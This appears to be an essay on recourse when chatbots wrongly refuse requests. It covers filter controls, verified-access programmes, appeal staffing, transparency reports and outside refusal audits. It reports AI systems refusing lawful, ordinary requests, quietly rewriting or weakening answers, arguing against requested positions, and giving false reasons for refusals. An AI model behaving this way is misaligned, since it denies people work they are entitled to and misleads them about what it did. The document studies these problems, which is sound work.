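Some filters protect users from text that might offend them, and the provider could let users decide whether to see it. Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024), in *Recourse for Reclamation*, tested this with a chatbot and a toxicity filter. Such filters often mistake the ordinary language of minority groups for abuse. A filter might block the answer to "What is queer theory?" because of the word "queer".

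The filter used Perspective, a Google service that estimates the probability that a piece of text is toxic. Most filters have one cut-off and block everything above it. The researchers used two. The chatbot showed any reply that scored below 0.35 and blocked any that scored 0.7 or more. Between those values, it told the user which phrases had caused the problem and which categories they seemed to fall into, such as insult or profanity, and asked two questions:

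- Do you want to see the reply?
- Should the filter block replies like this in future?

A user who declined to view a reply would not see those phrases again in that session. A user who viewed it could allow the phrases from then on, block them, or decide later.

Thirty volunteers from Google DeepMind took part, and the researchers analysed the results of the 27 who passed an attention check. Each had two conversations of up to ten minutes about identity with Chinchilla, a language model. In one conversation, the filter had a single fixed cut-off and replaced blocked replies with "I don't know." In the other, participants had the new controls.

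Whenever the chatbot offered a blocked reply, the participants chose to see it. They allowed similar replies in future 68% of the time, refused them 15% of the time and otherwise postponed the choice. The filter intervened an average of 2.4 times per conversation, compared with 4.8 under the fixed cut-off. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, the chatbot scored 66.8 with the controls and 58.9 without them (95% confidence interval for the difference: about 3 to 14 points).

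However, participants felt less in control with the controls than without them. Their agreement that the chatbot's responses were easy to modify fell by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Chien and colleagues suggest that the controls may have raised expectations that the chatbot then failed to meet. That seems plausible, because participants could reveal a hidden reply but couldn't change it.

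This was a small pilot study. The volunteers came from internal groups interested in responsible AI, so they may have been unusually curious about what a filter hides. The researchers also set the cut-offs low so that the filter would act often. They did not ask the volunteers about race, sexuality or disability, so the results can't show whether the controls helped the people whom toxicity filters most often misjudge.

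Commercial services mostly offer this kind of control to businesses. Google and Microsoft let developers adjust the filters for categories such as hate speech and sexual content, and the app's users get whatever the developer chose. Google has announced that it will close Perspective after 2026, so anyone repeating the experiment will need another way to score text.

The method has two limits that better software wouldn't remove. It works only when a filter has blocked a finished reply, and a model that refuses because of its training hasn't written one. It is also suitable only when the risk falls on the user. A user can reasonably choose to accept rude language, but can't accept the risk of a nerve agent on behalf of other people.

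### Access for people who can prove their work

For subjects that could endanger others, providers have started to relax their filters for people whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work", because the same skill can repair a weakness or exploit it. Anyone can still use those models to review code or patch known flaws. Security professionals who need more can apply for one of three tiers of access, described on Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*.

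Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. It is open to organisations and to individuals on a paid plan, including independent researchers and bug bounty hunters. Individuals show a government-issued photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describe their security work. Organisations supply their registration details and confirm that they meet certain security standards. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

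Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations, allows authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to find weaknesses. A testing firm needs recognised credentials, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without them can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can show recent work. Anthropic aims to complete reviews within two weeks, but they currently take longer because of demand. For Specialized Access, which covers tests on systems such as power grids, Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government and sets no target for how long this takes.

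An applicant whom Anthropic rejects can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. That satisfies the condition about adding information. But Anthropic doesn't promise a different reviewer or an explanation, and its procedure includes no appeal. The company may also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed general grounds for refusing an organisation, including the legal environment in which it operates, the risk that someone could compel it to share access, and having mainly military, intelligence or police customers. A rejected applicant could at least use this list to guess why Anthropic refused.

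OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red, and separate processes for individuals and organisations. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, individuals need a paid plan, a successful identity check and a physical security key that meets a particular technical standard. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes a government ID. OpenAI rejects anyone under 18 and doesn't offer the programme in every region. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that reviewers also consider an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This criterion probably helps established professionals more than beginners.

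A rejected individual can try again if the system offers another attempt, but Support can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported passing the identity check but still being told that the account was unverified or ineligible. A support representative replied that verification "does not support retries or appeals", although the researcher's screen kept suggesting a retry. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. Another user wrote in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* that OpenAI's email about losing access told them to contact Support about any error, but Support then said the result was outside its control.

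These two users' reports may not be typical. But OpenAI itself describes a case where it was at fault. After fixing a technical problem in its verification process, it removed Daybreak Blue from the affected accounts, apologised, and invited those users to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

OpenAI offers approved users something closer to recourse against a single refusal. If a filter blocks a clearly defensive request, they can send Support the error message, the time and the request ID, but OpenAI doesn't promise them a decision with reasons.

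The biology programmes are mainly for institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is a form for organisations, which must prove their identity and show that the research fits their mission. The approved uses include supervised scientific education and work on vaccines and diagnostics. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, and the form doesn't mention an appeal. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a specialised model available to organisations with business agreements and to academic laboratories at American universities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs life scientists to a separate verification programme, also for vetted organisations.

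OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. When one of them complained on the company's forum, in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, the official reply was to apply for trusted access.

The pharmacy student can't do that alone. A university might apply on behalf of a supervised course, but someone revising at home with a subscription app has no institution to vouch for them. Anthropic's security programme wouldn't help, because it leaves the biology filters in place. A freelance penetration tester can't get Red Team Access as an individual. A woman who suspects her former partner has put spyware on her phone may need to know how such programs hide, but she doesn't do security work, can't wait two days, and may not want to hand over her passport.

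Someone reviewing an appeal over a single request about malware can't tell whether the sender is a security defender. Verified access solves this problem with one identity check, which can cover thousands of later requests. It works best for people who trigger the same filter every day.

A rejected application, though, deserves a human appeal more than a single refusal does, because the rejection shuts a person out of a whole field of work for as long as it stands. These appeals would also take fairly little staff time. If a provider received 10,000 applications a week and rejected 2,000, and half of the rejected applicants appealed, the appeals would take 500 hours at 30 minutes each, or the working week of about 13 people.

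### How many reviewers appeals would need

Appeals against ordinary refusals are a much larger undertaking. Assume that a provider handles one billion requests a day, refuses 1% of them, and receives appeals against 1% of the refusals:

1,000,000,000 × 1% × 1% = 100,000 appeals a day

100,000 × 3 minutes = 5,000 hours

5,000 hours ÷ 8 = 625 reviewers

Those 625 people would have to work seven days a week. With a five-day week, the provider would need 875. At $25 an hour, paying them would cost about $46 million a year, which a company that serves a billion requests a day could probably afford.

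Three minutes is more than enough to review a refused request for a limerick, but far too little for a question about viral proteins. If 5% of the appeals went to a specialist for half an hour each, the total review time would rise to 7,250 hours. The Santa Clara Principles also call for reviewers who know the language and the cultural context, so the provider couldn't simply hire everyone in one city.

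The appeal rate is the least certain figure. Users would probably appeal more often if it took one click than if they had to fill in a form, so a provider that wants few appeals has a reason to make the form tedious.

Human review can also expose private information. A removed post was usually meant for other people to read, but a chatbot conversation may contain a diagnosis or the details of a divorce. A provider should ask the user before showing the exchange to a reviewer, and let the user send only the relevant part. If the provider has kept no copy, as some business customers require, the user would have to supply the text.

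A provider could reduce the work by reviewing only a random sample of appeals, or only the most serious ones. Suppose 2% of appeals are serious and each of those takes ten minutes to review.

| Approach | Appeals reviewed a day | Hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every appeal | 100,000 | 5,000 | 625 |
| A random sample | 1,000 | 50 | 6 or 7 |
| Serious cases only | 2,000 | 333 | 42 |

The sample is an efficient way to find faults. If reviewers judged 30% of the 1,000 refusals to be wrong, the true share among all that day's appeals would probably be within three percentage points of that. After a week, the provider could make similar estimates for each main subject. It should also sample refusals that nobody appealed, because people who appeal are not typical of everyone the model refuses.

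But a sample helps the other 99,000 people only if the provider uses it to change the filter. Sampling is defensible when the provider does this, because many of the appeals would be about the same mistake, and correcting it would also help users who never complained. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology classifier, because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the release, and later narrowed it. That change achieved more than any number of individual rulings on questions like "What is protein?" would have.

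Reviewing only serious cases does more for the people who have the most to lose. Serious cases could include a blocked application for a public benefit, a flyer for a march this weekend, or a restriction on a whole account. But this approach requires sorting the appeals. Many users will call their appeals urgent if they classify their own, and software may misclassify an appeal because of the same words that caused the filter's mistake.

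Using both methods would take about 48 reviewers, less than a tenth of the number needed to hear everyone. The sample would answer most of Douek's objection that individual appeals do little to improve a system, and a person would still hear the serious cases. Other users would have a report button. A provider that chose this arrangement should tell users plainly that most reports get no individual reply.

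### What account bans show

Providers already hear appeals when they ban accounts. From July to December 2025, Anthropic banned about 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. These figures come from Anthropic's transparency reporting, as cited by No AI Lockout, a student-led campaign for fairer procedures.

The number of appeals was about 3.6% of the number of bans, and about 3.3% of the appeals succeeded. If people appealed refusals at the same rate, the provider in the earlier example would need about 2,240 reviewers instead of 625. People would probably appeal refusals less often, since losing an account is much worse than losing one answer.

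The low success rate of appeals could mean that nearly all the bans were right. Many banned accounts may belong to spammers or to people with several accounts, who appeal out of habit or not at all. The low rate could also mean that reviewers rarely look hard enough to find a mistake. The totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but the reasons given to users might be.

In the case that led to the campaign, a father on one of Anthropic's more expensive plans lost his account and access to his old conversations after a notice citing suspicious signals and the company's usage policy. No AI Lockout says that he appealed, then sent several more emails over three or four weeks, and got a final reply that cited "a violation of our Usage Policy" without naming the rule or the conduct. The campaign has told only the family's side, and Anthropic may have had good grounds for the ban.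 But if the account is accurate, the reply did not meet the condition of a reasoned result, because he couldn't tell from it whether the company had considered anything he wrote.

Anthropic says on a page about identity checks that it can consult a user's verification records when reviewing an appeal. These records could help show that an account belongs to a real person, but not that the person followed the rules.

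A wrong decision to restore an account can be worse than a wrong ban. Ho (2026), in *A California Court Just Ordered OpenAI to Ban a User From ChatGPT*, describes *Doe v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit that a woman filed in San Francisco. She alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT while stalking her for months, including to produce fake psychological reports about her that he sent to her family and clients. OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged his account for activity involving mass casualty weapons and banned it. The company upheld the ban on appeal, but restored the account the next day and apologised to him. When she later sent a detailed report of the abuse, OpenAI called it "extremely serious and troubling" but, on Ho's account, took no action.

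On 13 April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man off ChatGPT until a hearing on 6 May. Ho, a lawyer who blogs for a consultancy, draws much of his account from the woman's complaint, so these are still allegations in an early-stage lawsuit.

If these claims are true, the flag did not match the danger. A reviewer who asked only whether the man was building a weapon might well have decided that the system had made a mistake, even though the same conversations might have contained plenty of evidence of harassment. When one question about botulinum toxin triggers a filter, a reviewer need only check whether the filter chose the right category. But before restoring an account banned for suspected violence, a reviewer should look at the rest of its record, and a second person should approve the decision.

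The woman also had no part in the man's appeal. The Santa Clara Principles extend appeals to people who flag content that a platform then leaves up. A chatbot provider could similarly let someone who reports a dangerous user ask for another review, without showing them the user's conversations. Ho complains instead that the court was unfair to the man, because it cut off his access without hearing him and, as far as Ho could learn, without considering his right to free speech.

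### How often outside bodies disagree with platforms

The European Commission reported that the outside bodies certified under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, a body based in Dublin, reported in its first transparency report that it had sided against the platform in over three quarters of its more than 1,500 decisions. These include default decisions, which it makes in the user's favour when a platform doesn't send it the content in dispute.

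An outside body can overturn half of the decisions it reviews even if the platform is rarely wrong, because users may be more likely to contest wrong removals than correct ones. Suppose a platform takes down a million posts and 2% of the removals, or 20,000, are wrong. If one in 100 of the users affected by those errors complains to an outside body, it receives 200 justified complaints. If one in 4,900 of the other users complains, it also receives 200 unjustified ones. The body then overturns half of the removals it reviews, although the platform was right 98% of the time.

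The results do show that platforms leave many errors uncorrected, even when users are determined enough to pursue them. They also give some reason to question low success rates in companies' internal appeals. The gap between Anthropic's 3.3% and the Commission's 52% doesn't prove that Anthropic's reviewers are too strict, because the figures cover different companies, different decisions and differently selected complainants. An outside reviewer could find out whether they are by rechecking a few hundred appeals that Anthropic rejected.

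Ordinary refusals fall outside the EU system, but a provider could voluntarily set up something similar. An outside body couldn't hear 100,000 cases a day, but it could choose a few that raise a common problem, such as whether a rule against political persuasion should cover protest flyers. The provider could agree to apply each ruling to all users. The default decisions in Dublin suggest that the provider would have to hand over the conversation and the record of what blocked the answer, because otherwise the body would be ruling on the user's word alone.

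### When the answer comes too late

A platform can restore a post it wrongly deleted, but by the time a chatbot provider reruns a wrongly refused request, the user may no longer need the answer. The march or exam that prompted the question may be over, and a parent who asked about paracetamol at two in the morning will have either found the leaflet or guessed the dose.

Speed matters most in urgent cases, so users need recourse within the conversation. An automatic second review might take seconds. Open fallback also gives some immediate help, because the user has the weaker model's answer while they contest the block.

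Once it is too late for an answer to help, refunding its price would be almost meaningless. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, so an answer of a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) costs four cents. A written acknowledgement could be worth much more. A student might use it to ask for an extension, and a programmer could use it to show a client why the work was late.

A provider that wrongly bans a subscriber should restore the account with its conversations and refund the days the user couldn't use. If it won't restore the account, it could let the user download their work, unless the material is dangerous. Allowing downloads, which No AI Lockout asks for, would reduce the harm of a mistaken ban even if the appeal took a month.

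The settlements that Kaye wanted for some mistaken removals could also make sense for refusals, but the loss will usually be hard to prove. An organiser can't easily show how many more people a better flyer would have brought to the march, particularly if another chatbot would have written one in a minute. The claim is stronger when the user couldn't go elsewhere, as when a housing office's chatbot cuts off an application and the deadline passes. Even then, the office should accept the application late rather than pay for the lost time.

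## Publishing figures and checking them from outside

Most people whom a chatbot wrongly refuses never complain, so nobody can judge a provider's filters from appeals alone. Under the Numbers principle of the Santa Clara Principles, platforms should publish totals so that users and researchers can understand the whole system. Chatbot providers could do the same with a few changes, and researchers can check some of the figures by sending the chatbots their own test questions.

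### What a provider should count

The Santa Clara Principles count posts and accounts. For a chatbot the natural unit is the request, and a useful quarterly report would include:

- how many requests the service received and refused, by subject, language and country, with the model's own refusals separate from blocks by a safety classifier;
- how many requests it passed to a weaker model, by subject;
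- false positive rates, and how the provider estimated them;
- how many refusals users disputed, how many of those a person reviewed, and how many the provider reversed;
- government requests to change what the chatbot says, by country and requesting body, whether formal or informal, and what the company changed in response.

The first figure takes more work to produce than a platform's count of deleted posts, because a model's own refusals leave no log entry. The provider has to run software that recognises them or have people label a sample of conversations.

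False positive rates depend on what the provider counts as a mistake. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". If the company intends its biology classifier to catch toxicology, blocking a pharmacy student's question about botulinum toxin is not a false positive. A provider could cut false positives to zero on this definition and still refuse every toxicology student. Providers should therefore report the harmless requests a filter blocks by accident separately from those it blocks by design.

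A published error rate also depends on its denominator. If a filter flags 10,000 of 10 million requests and 4,000 of those flags are wrong, the provider can truthfully say that it wrongly flagged 0.04% of requests or that 40% of its flags were wrong. A company would probably rather publish the first figure, but a user who has just been flagged learns more from the second. The report also needs an estimate of false negatives, which Anthropic defines as restricted content that a classifier misses, because without one a provider could improve its numbers by switching the filter off.

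### What the companies publish now

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, updated in July 2026, gives totals for banned accounts and child safety reports, and links to reports on government requests for data. It also shows that the company overturned 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, a success rate of about 11%, up from 3.3% in the previous half-year. The page has no counts of refusals or fallbacks.

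OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page doesn't have them either. It lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, more than twice the 309 in OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the previous six months. Both totals cover requests for information about users, so a government's request that ChatGPT stop criticising a minister wouldn't belong in either.

The Digital Services Act requires more detailed reports. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT itself as well as its search function and custom GPTs. OpenAI received no orders from EU member states in 2025 to act against illegal content or provide information. That figure counts only formal orders under the Act, so it can't rule out informal pressure or demands from governments outside the EU.

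The letter also shows that readers can't always tell from a category's label what it counts. OpenAI counts warnings to users as "suspension" of the service, and records two actions if it removes an item and also closes the account. Its definition of a moderation measure includes anything that affects the availability of information, which could arguably cover a refused answer. But OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page doesn't include refusals in its list of enforcement actions, which covers account restrictions, warnings, limits on sharing, blocked search results, restrictions on custom GPTs and forum moderation.

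Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the Act. Its overview describes the model's training and prompt classifiers as protections in addition to the moderation in the report. The overview therefore describes what makes Claude refuse but gives no figure for how often it does.

Google publishes more about government requests. Its *EU DSA Report* gives figures for orders about its designated search engine and platforms, and refers readers to separate worldwide reports on requests to remove content. The Future of Free Speech (2025) judged Google the most open of eight AI companies about government requests, but found openness limited overall. Removing a page from search results is different from changing how Gemini answers a question, so a chatbot report would need a separate category for changes to answers.

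System cards fill some of the gaps, but a company usually publishes only one per model and chooses the tests itself.

| Measure | Nearest published information | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by subject, language and country | Google says it worked to reduce Gemini's refusals of harmless requests | Regular counts from real use, with a breakdown |
| Fallbacks | Anthropic estimated at launch that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions | Updated figures by subject |
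| False positives | Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has fewer than Fable 5 had at launch | A rate, and a count of harmless requests blocked by design |
| Reviews and reversals | Anthropic gives totals for account bans; OpenAI's EU report includes complaints about moderation | Results for disputed refusals |
| Government requests that affect answers | OpenAI and Anthropic report requests for user data; Google also reports requests to remove content | A separate count of requests to change a chatbot's answers |

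### Why the mix of requests matters

A single refusal rate would not fill the first gap. Anthropic's estimate for Fable 5 was under 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, gives two other figures. The testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks in a general set of tests, mostly on science questions. Another company, Vals AI, reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. All three figures can be right, because ordinary users mostly ask about other subjects.

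The mix of requests can even reverse a comparison between providers. In this invented example, Provider B refuses a larger share of each kind of request but has the lower overall refusal rate, because its users seldom ask about biology.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 2% | 4% |
| Biology requests refused | 50% | 60% |
| Share of requests that concern biology | 10% | 1% |
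| Overall refusal rate | 6.8% | 4.6% |

A rate can also fall without any change to the filter, if biologists get tired of refusals and take their questions elsewhere. Providers should therefore publish rates for each subject, along with the number of requests each rate is based on. They could also report results on a common set of test requests, so that readers can compare companies. Part of that set would have to stay secret, or companies could train their models to pass it.

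Even a refusal rate for one subject doesn't show whether the refusals were right. If a model refuses half of all questions about toxins, readers also need an estimate of how many of those questions were dangerous.

### The same articles every two weeks

Outsiders can't see a provider's traffic, but they can keep their own requests constant and watch for changes in the responses. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes AI Watchman, a system that does this. The researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched these to 3,121 Wikipedia articles, fixed the version of each article, and translated them all into Chinese.

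About every two weeks in the summer of 2025, the system prompted each model to repeat every article word for word. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and, after its August release, GPT-5, as well as DeepSeek-V3 in English and Chinese. Each week it also ran the articles through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier developers can use to check text. Wikipedia's tone is neutral, so a refusal is probably due more to the subject than to provocative wording.

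The software counted a reply as a refusal if it contained an error code or one of a list of phrases, such as "I can't repeat". The researchers compiled the list by reading the first round of replies. When a GPT model rejected an article as too long, the software cut the article to 19,000 characters, roughly the median length, and tried again. The researchers added this second attempt in mid-August.

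| System | All articles refused or flagged | Articles on topics sensitive in China | Articles with inconsistent results between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 173 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 62 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% | 92 |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% | 7 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | 3 |

DeepSeek refused nearly a third of the articles on topics sensitive in China, and almost exactly the same ones each time, although its overall refusal rate looks unremarkable. GPT-4.1's refusals were much less predictable.

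Two changes stood out. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In the first week of September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards. OpenAI announced no policy change on abortion. The researchers note that Texas legislators passed a bill against mailing abortion pills that same week, but they call any connection speculative.

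The counts behind these percentages are small. Each topic had at most ten articles, so the rise for Israel involved no more than four articles, and the rise for abortion on GPT-5 came from two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". To check whether chance could explain the abortion results, the researchers sent several articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" explicitly 88 times. It never refused "Skilled worker", included for comparison. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the researchers had recorded no refusal of that article in the regular rounds.

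The researchers concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased. That seems reasonable, but they had no similar set of 100 runs from before the change. A model that refuses an article three times in four can easily accept it in one round and refuse it in the next, even if the model hasn't changed.

The stated reasons also varied by model. Length was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals but only 5.2% of GPT-5's. GPT-5's stated reasons were more often content policy, claims it couldn't verify, or legal risks such as defamation. Violence accounted for 81.5% of the moderation endpoint's flags. One of the flagged texts was a biography of Joe Biden that describes the car crash that killed his first wife and their daughter.

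These shares reflect the reasons the systems gave, which may not be what caused the refusals. GPT-4.1's stated reason for refusing to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs was its length, yet the researchers counted more than 380 times when it repeated longer articles. Some refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying. A provider that published figures on refusals by reason would have the same problem unless it took the reasons from its own records.

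The test has other limits. Few people ask a chatbot to recite encyclopedia articles, and a model that won't repeat an article may still answer questions about it. The published refusal rates also don't count replies that change the text without saying so. DeepSeek replaced a passage about Taiwan with a statement that the island is an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 sometimes summarised an article or removed parts of it, so some of its improvement over GPT-4.1 may come from withholding text differently.

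Cost also limits this kind of monitoring. The researchers estimate that weekly tests of the three models would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year. Repeating each request 100 times would raise the cost above $1 million.

### Fewer refusals of political requests

The Future of Free Speech think tank has instead tested requests people might plausibly make. For its first review, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) asked six chatbots for arguments and Facebook posts on controversial subjects, such as whether transgender women should compete in women's sport. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the requests and often would argue only one side. The companies' rules on hate speech and disinformation were also too vague to meet human rights standards.

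The 2025 review put 64 lawful requests to each of eight models in August and September that year. Of these, 24 were for the arguments behind a position and 40 were for a Facebook post supporting one. The table shows the share each model accepted, with the 2024 result where there is one.

| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All requests | Company's 2024 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | |
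| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% | 95% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | |

Most models were more willing to explain a view than to promote it. Only two models, both Chinese, refused to provide arguments, and all of those refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre. The Future of Free Speech concluded that outright refusals had generally become rare, but it found modest evidence of "soft moderation", in which a model argues against the position the user asked it to support.

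The improvement since 2024 is large for Google and Anthropic, though part of it could be due to the prompts the think tank added. Smaller gaps, such as the four more requests that GPT-5 accepted than Claude Sonnet 4, mean little because the researchers sent each request only once, and only in English. They used the programming interface, but a check of 12 prompts per model in the ordinary chat interfaces found no significant difference. GPT-5's refusal rate was 20% here and 1.2% for the Wikipedia articles, which is another reason not to quote a refusal rate without saying which requests it covers.

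The companies' written rules had improved less. Seven of the eight had rules on hate speech and disinformation, but none clearly stated which legitimate aim the rules served. The eighth, xAI, had no rule on either. Only Mistral AI specified whom its hate speech rule protected, and OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba banned disinformation without defining it. Readers can learn little from a published count of refusals under a "disinformation" rule if nobody knows what the rule covers.

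All eight models are now more than a year old, so the table can't show how current chatbots behave. But another team could repeat the test, because the think tank published its prompts.

### How to run an audit

The following steps would give a researcher a sound test of whether a chatbot refuses to write political flyers more often for some countries than for others.

1. Write matched prompts. The two requests in each pair should have the same wording and purpose, and differ only in the country and its leader. Use many different pairs, since one unlucky phrase can trigger refusals. Decide in advance what will count as a refusal.
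2. Send each prompt several times, in random order, with a new conversation each time so that earlier replies can't influence later ones.
3. Record the date, the exact model version, the language, any system prompt, and whether the request went through an app or the programming interface. Send both halves of a pair on the same day, because a model can change within two weeks without a new name.
4. Hide the country and the name of the model from the people who label the replies. Replacing names with a placeholder works for most flyers. Two people should label each reply separately as a full answer, a partial answer, an evasion, a fallback or a refusal, and the researcher should report how often they agreed.
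5. Score the quality of the answers separately. A flyer that praises the leader it should criticise is a bad answer, and adding it to the refusals hides how the model failed.

Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5, one that included fallback answers from Opus 4.8 and one that counted every refusal as a failure. A customer who would accept a weaker model's answer needs the first score, and one who is paying specifically for Fable needs the second.

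### How many prompts are enough

The number of prompts depends on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one of the expected size (80% power). If *a* and *b* are the two refusal rates and *p* is their average, each group needs about this many independent prompts:

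n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (a − b)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. For refusal rates of 14% and 34%, which are the Oversight Board's figures for critical material about permissive and restrictive jurisdictions, the average is 24%:

[1.96 × 0.604 + 0.84 × 0.587]² ÷ 0.20² = 2.81 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 70.3

The researcher therefore needs 71 prompts in each group. Telling 14% from 15% would take about 19,400 in each group, because the top of the fraction falls only to 1.94 while the bottom shrinks to 0.0001. The formula treats the groups as separate samples. A researcher who compares the replies pair by pair can usually use fewer prompts.

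One person could write 71 good prompts in a few days, but nobody is going to write 19,400. A provider handles that many real requests in moments. Outsiders can find large differences, but small ones may be visible only in the provider's own data, which is a good reason to ask it for figures.

### Why repeats don't count as new prompts

Sending 14 prompts five times each gives much less information than sending 70 different prompts, because replies to the same prompt tend to agree. AI Watchman's reruns are an extreme case. Combining the 100 runs of "History of abortion" with the 100 runs of "Skilled worker" would give 200 replies and a refusal rate of 50%. The usual formula would give a margin of error of about seven percentage points, although the estimate rests on only two articles.

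Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1)r. *m* is the number of repeats, and *r* measures how closely replies to the same prompt agree, from 0 (no more than replies to different prompts) to 1 (always identical). With five repeats and an *r* of 0.8, the design effect is 4.2, so 70 replies give about as much information as 17 independent ones. To match 71 independent prompts, the researcher would need about 300 replies per group, from 60 prompts sent five times each. This uses 11 fewer prompts but more than four times as many requests.

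Repeated runs of the same prompt are still useful because they show whether a model always refuses a request or only sometimes. A user can get past an occasional refusal by asking again. Different prompts can also overlap. For example, testing 71 requests for flyers about the same president shows a lot about how a model handles requests about that president, but little about how it handles requests about other leaders.

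### Why hidden weakening is harder to find

A refusal is usually easy to recognise, and a researcher can count it without knowing the right answer. To detect a deliberately weakened answer, the researcher needs to know how good the answer would otherwise have been. In AI Watchman, the models were copying a known text, so a comparison would reveal any missing passage. An open question about chemistry has no original text to compare with the answer. Even with a known text, AI Watchman left undisclosed alterations out of its regular monitoring, because finding them meant reading hundreds of replies by hand.

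Weakening is also hard to see in an average. If a model normally completes 84% of programming tasks and a hidden filter cuts its success rate to 44% on one task in ten, the overall rate falls only to 80%. By the same formula, a researcher who knew which subject triggered the filter could detect the drop with 22 tasks per group, while one who didn't would need about 1,450 per group and would have to check whether every program worked.

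Even then, the researcher would need an unfiltered version of the model for comparison, which only the provider has. Earlier results are a poor substitute, because a software fault or an ordinary update could also explain a decline. A filter may also apply only to certain customers, so a university's test account might never trigger it. Anthropic, for example, estimated that its hidden limits on AI development would affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

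Outside testing therefore can't confirm that Anthropic is keeping its promise, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in June 2026, to tell users whenever it downgrades a request. Counting notices doesn't help, because the count misses the cases where Anthropic failed to send one. An auditor with access to the company's systems could take 1,000 logged interventions and check that each user received a notice. The auditor would also have to check whether the software can alter an answer without logging it.
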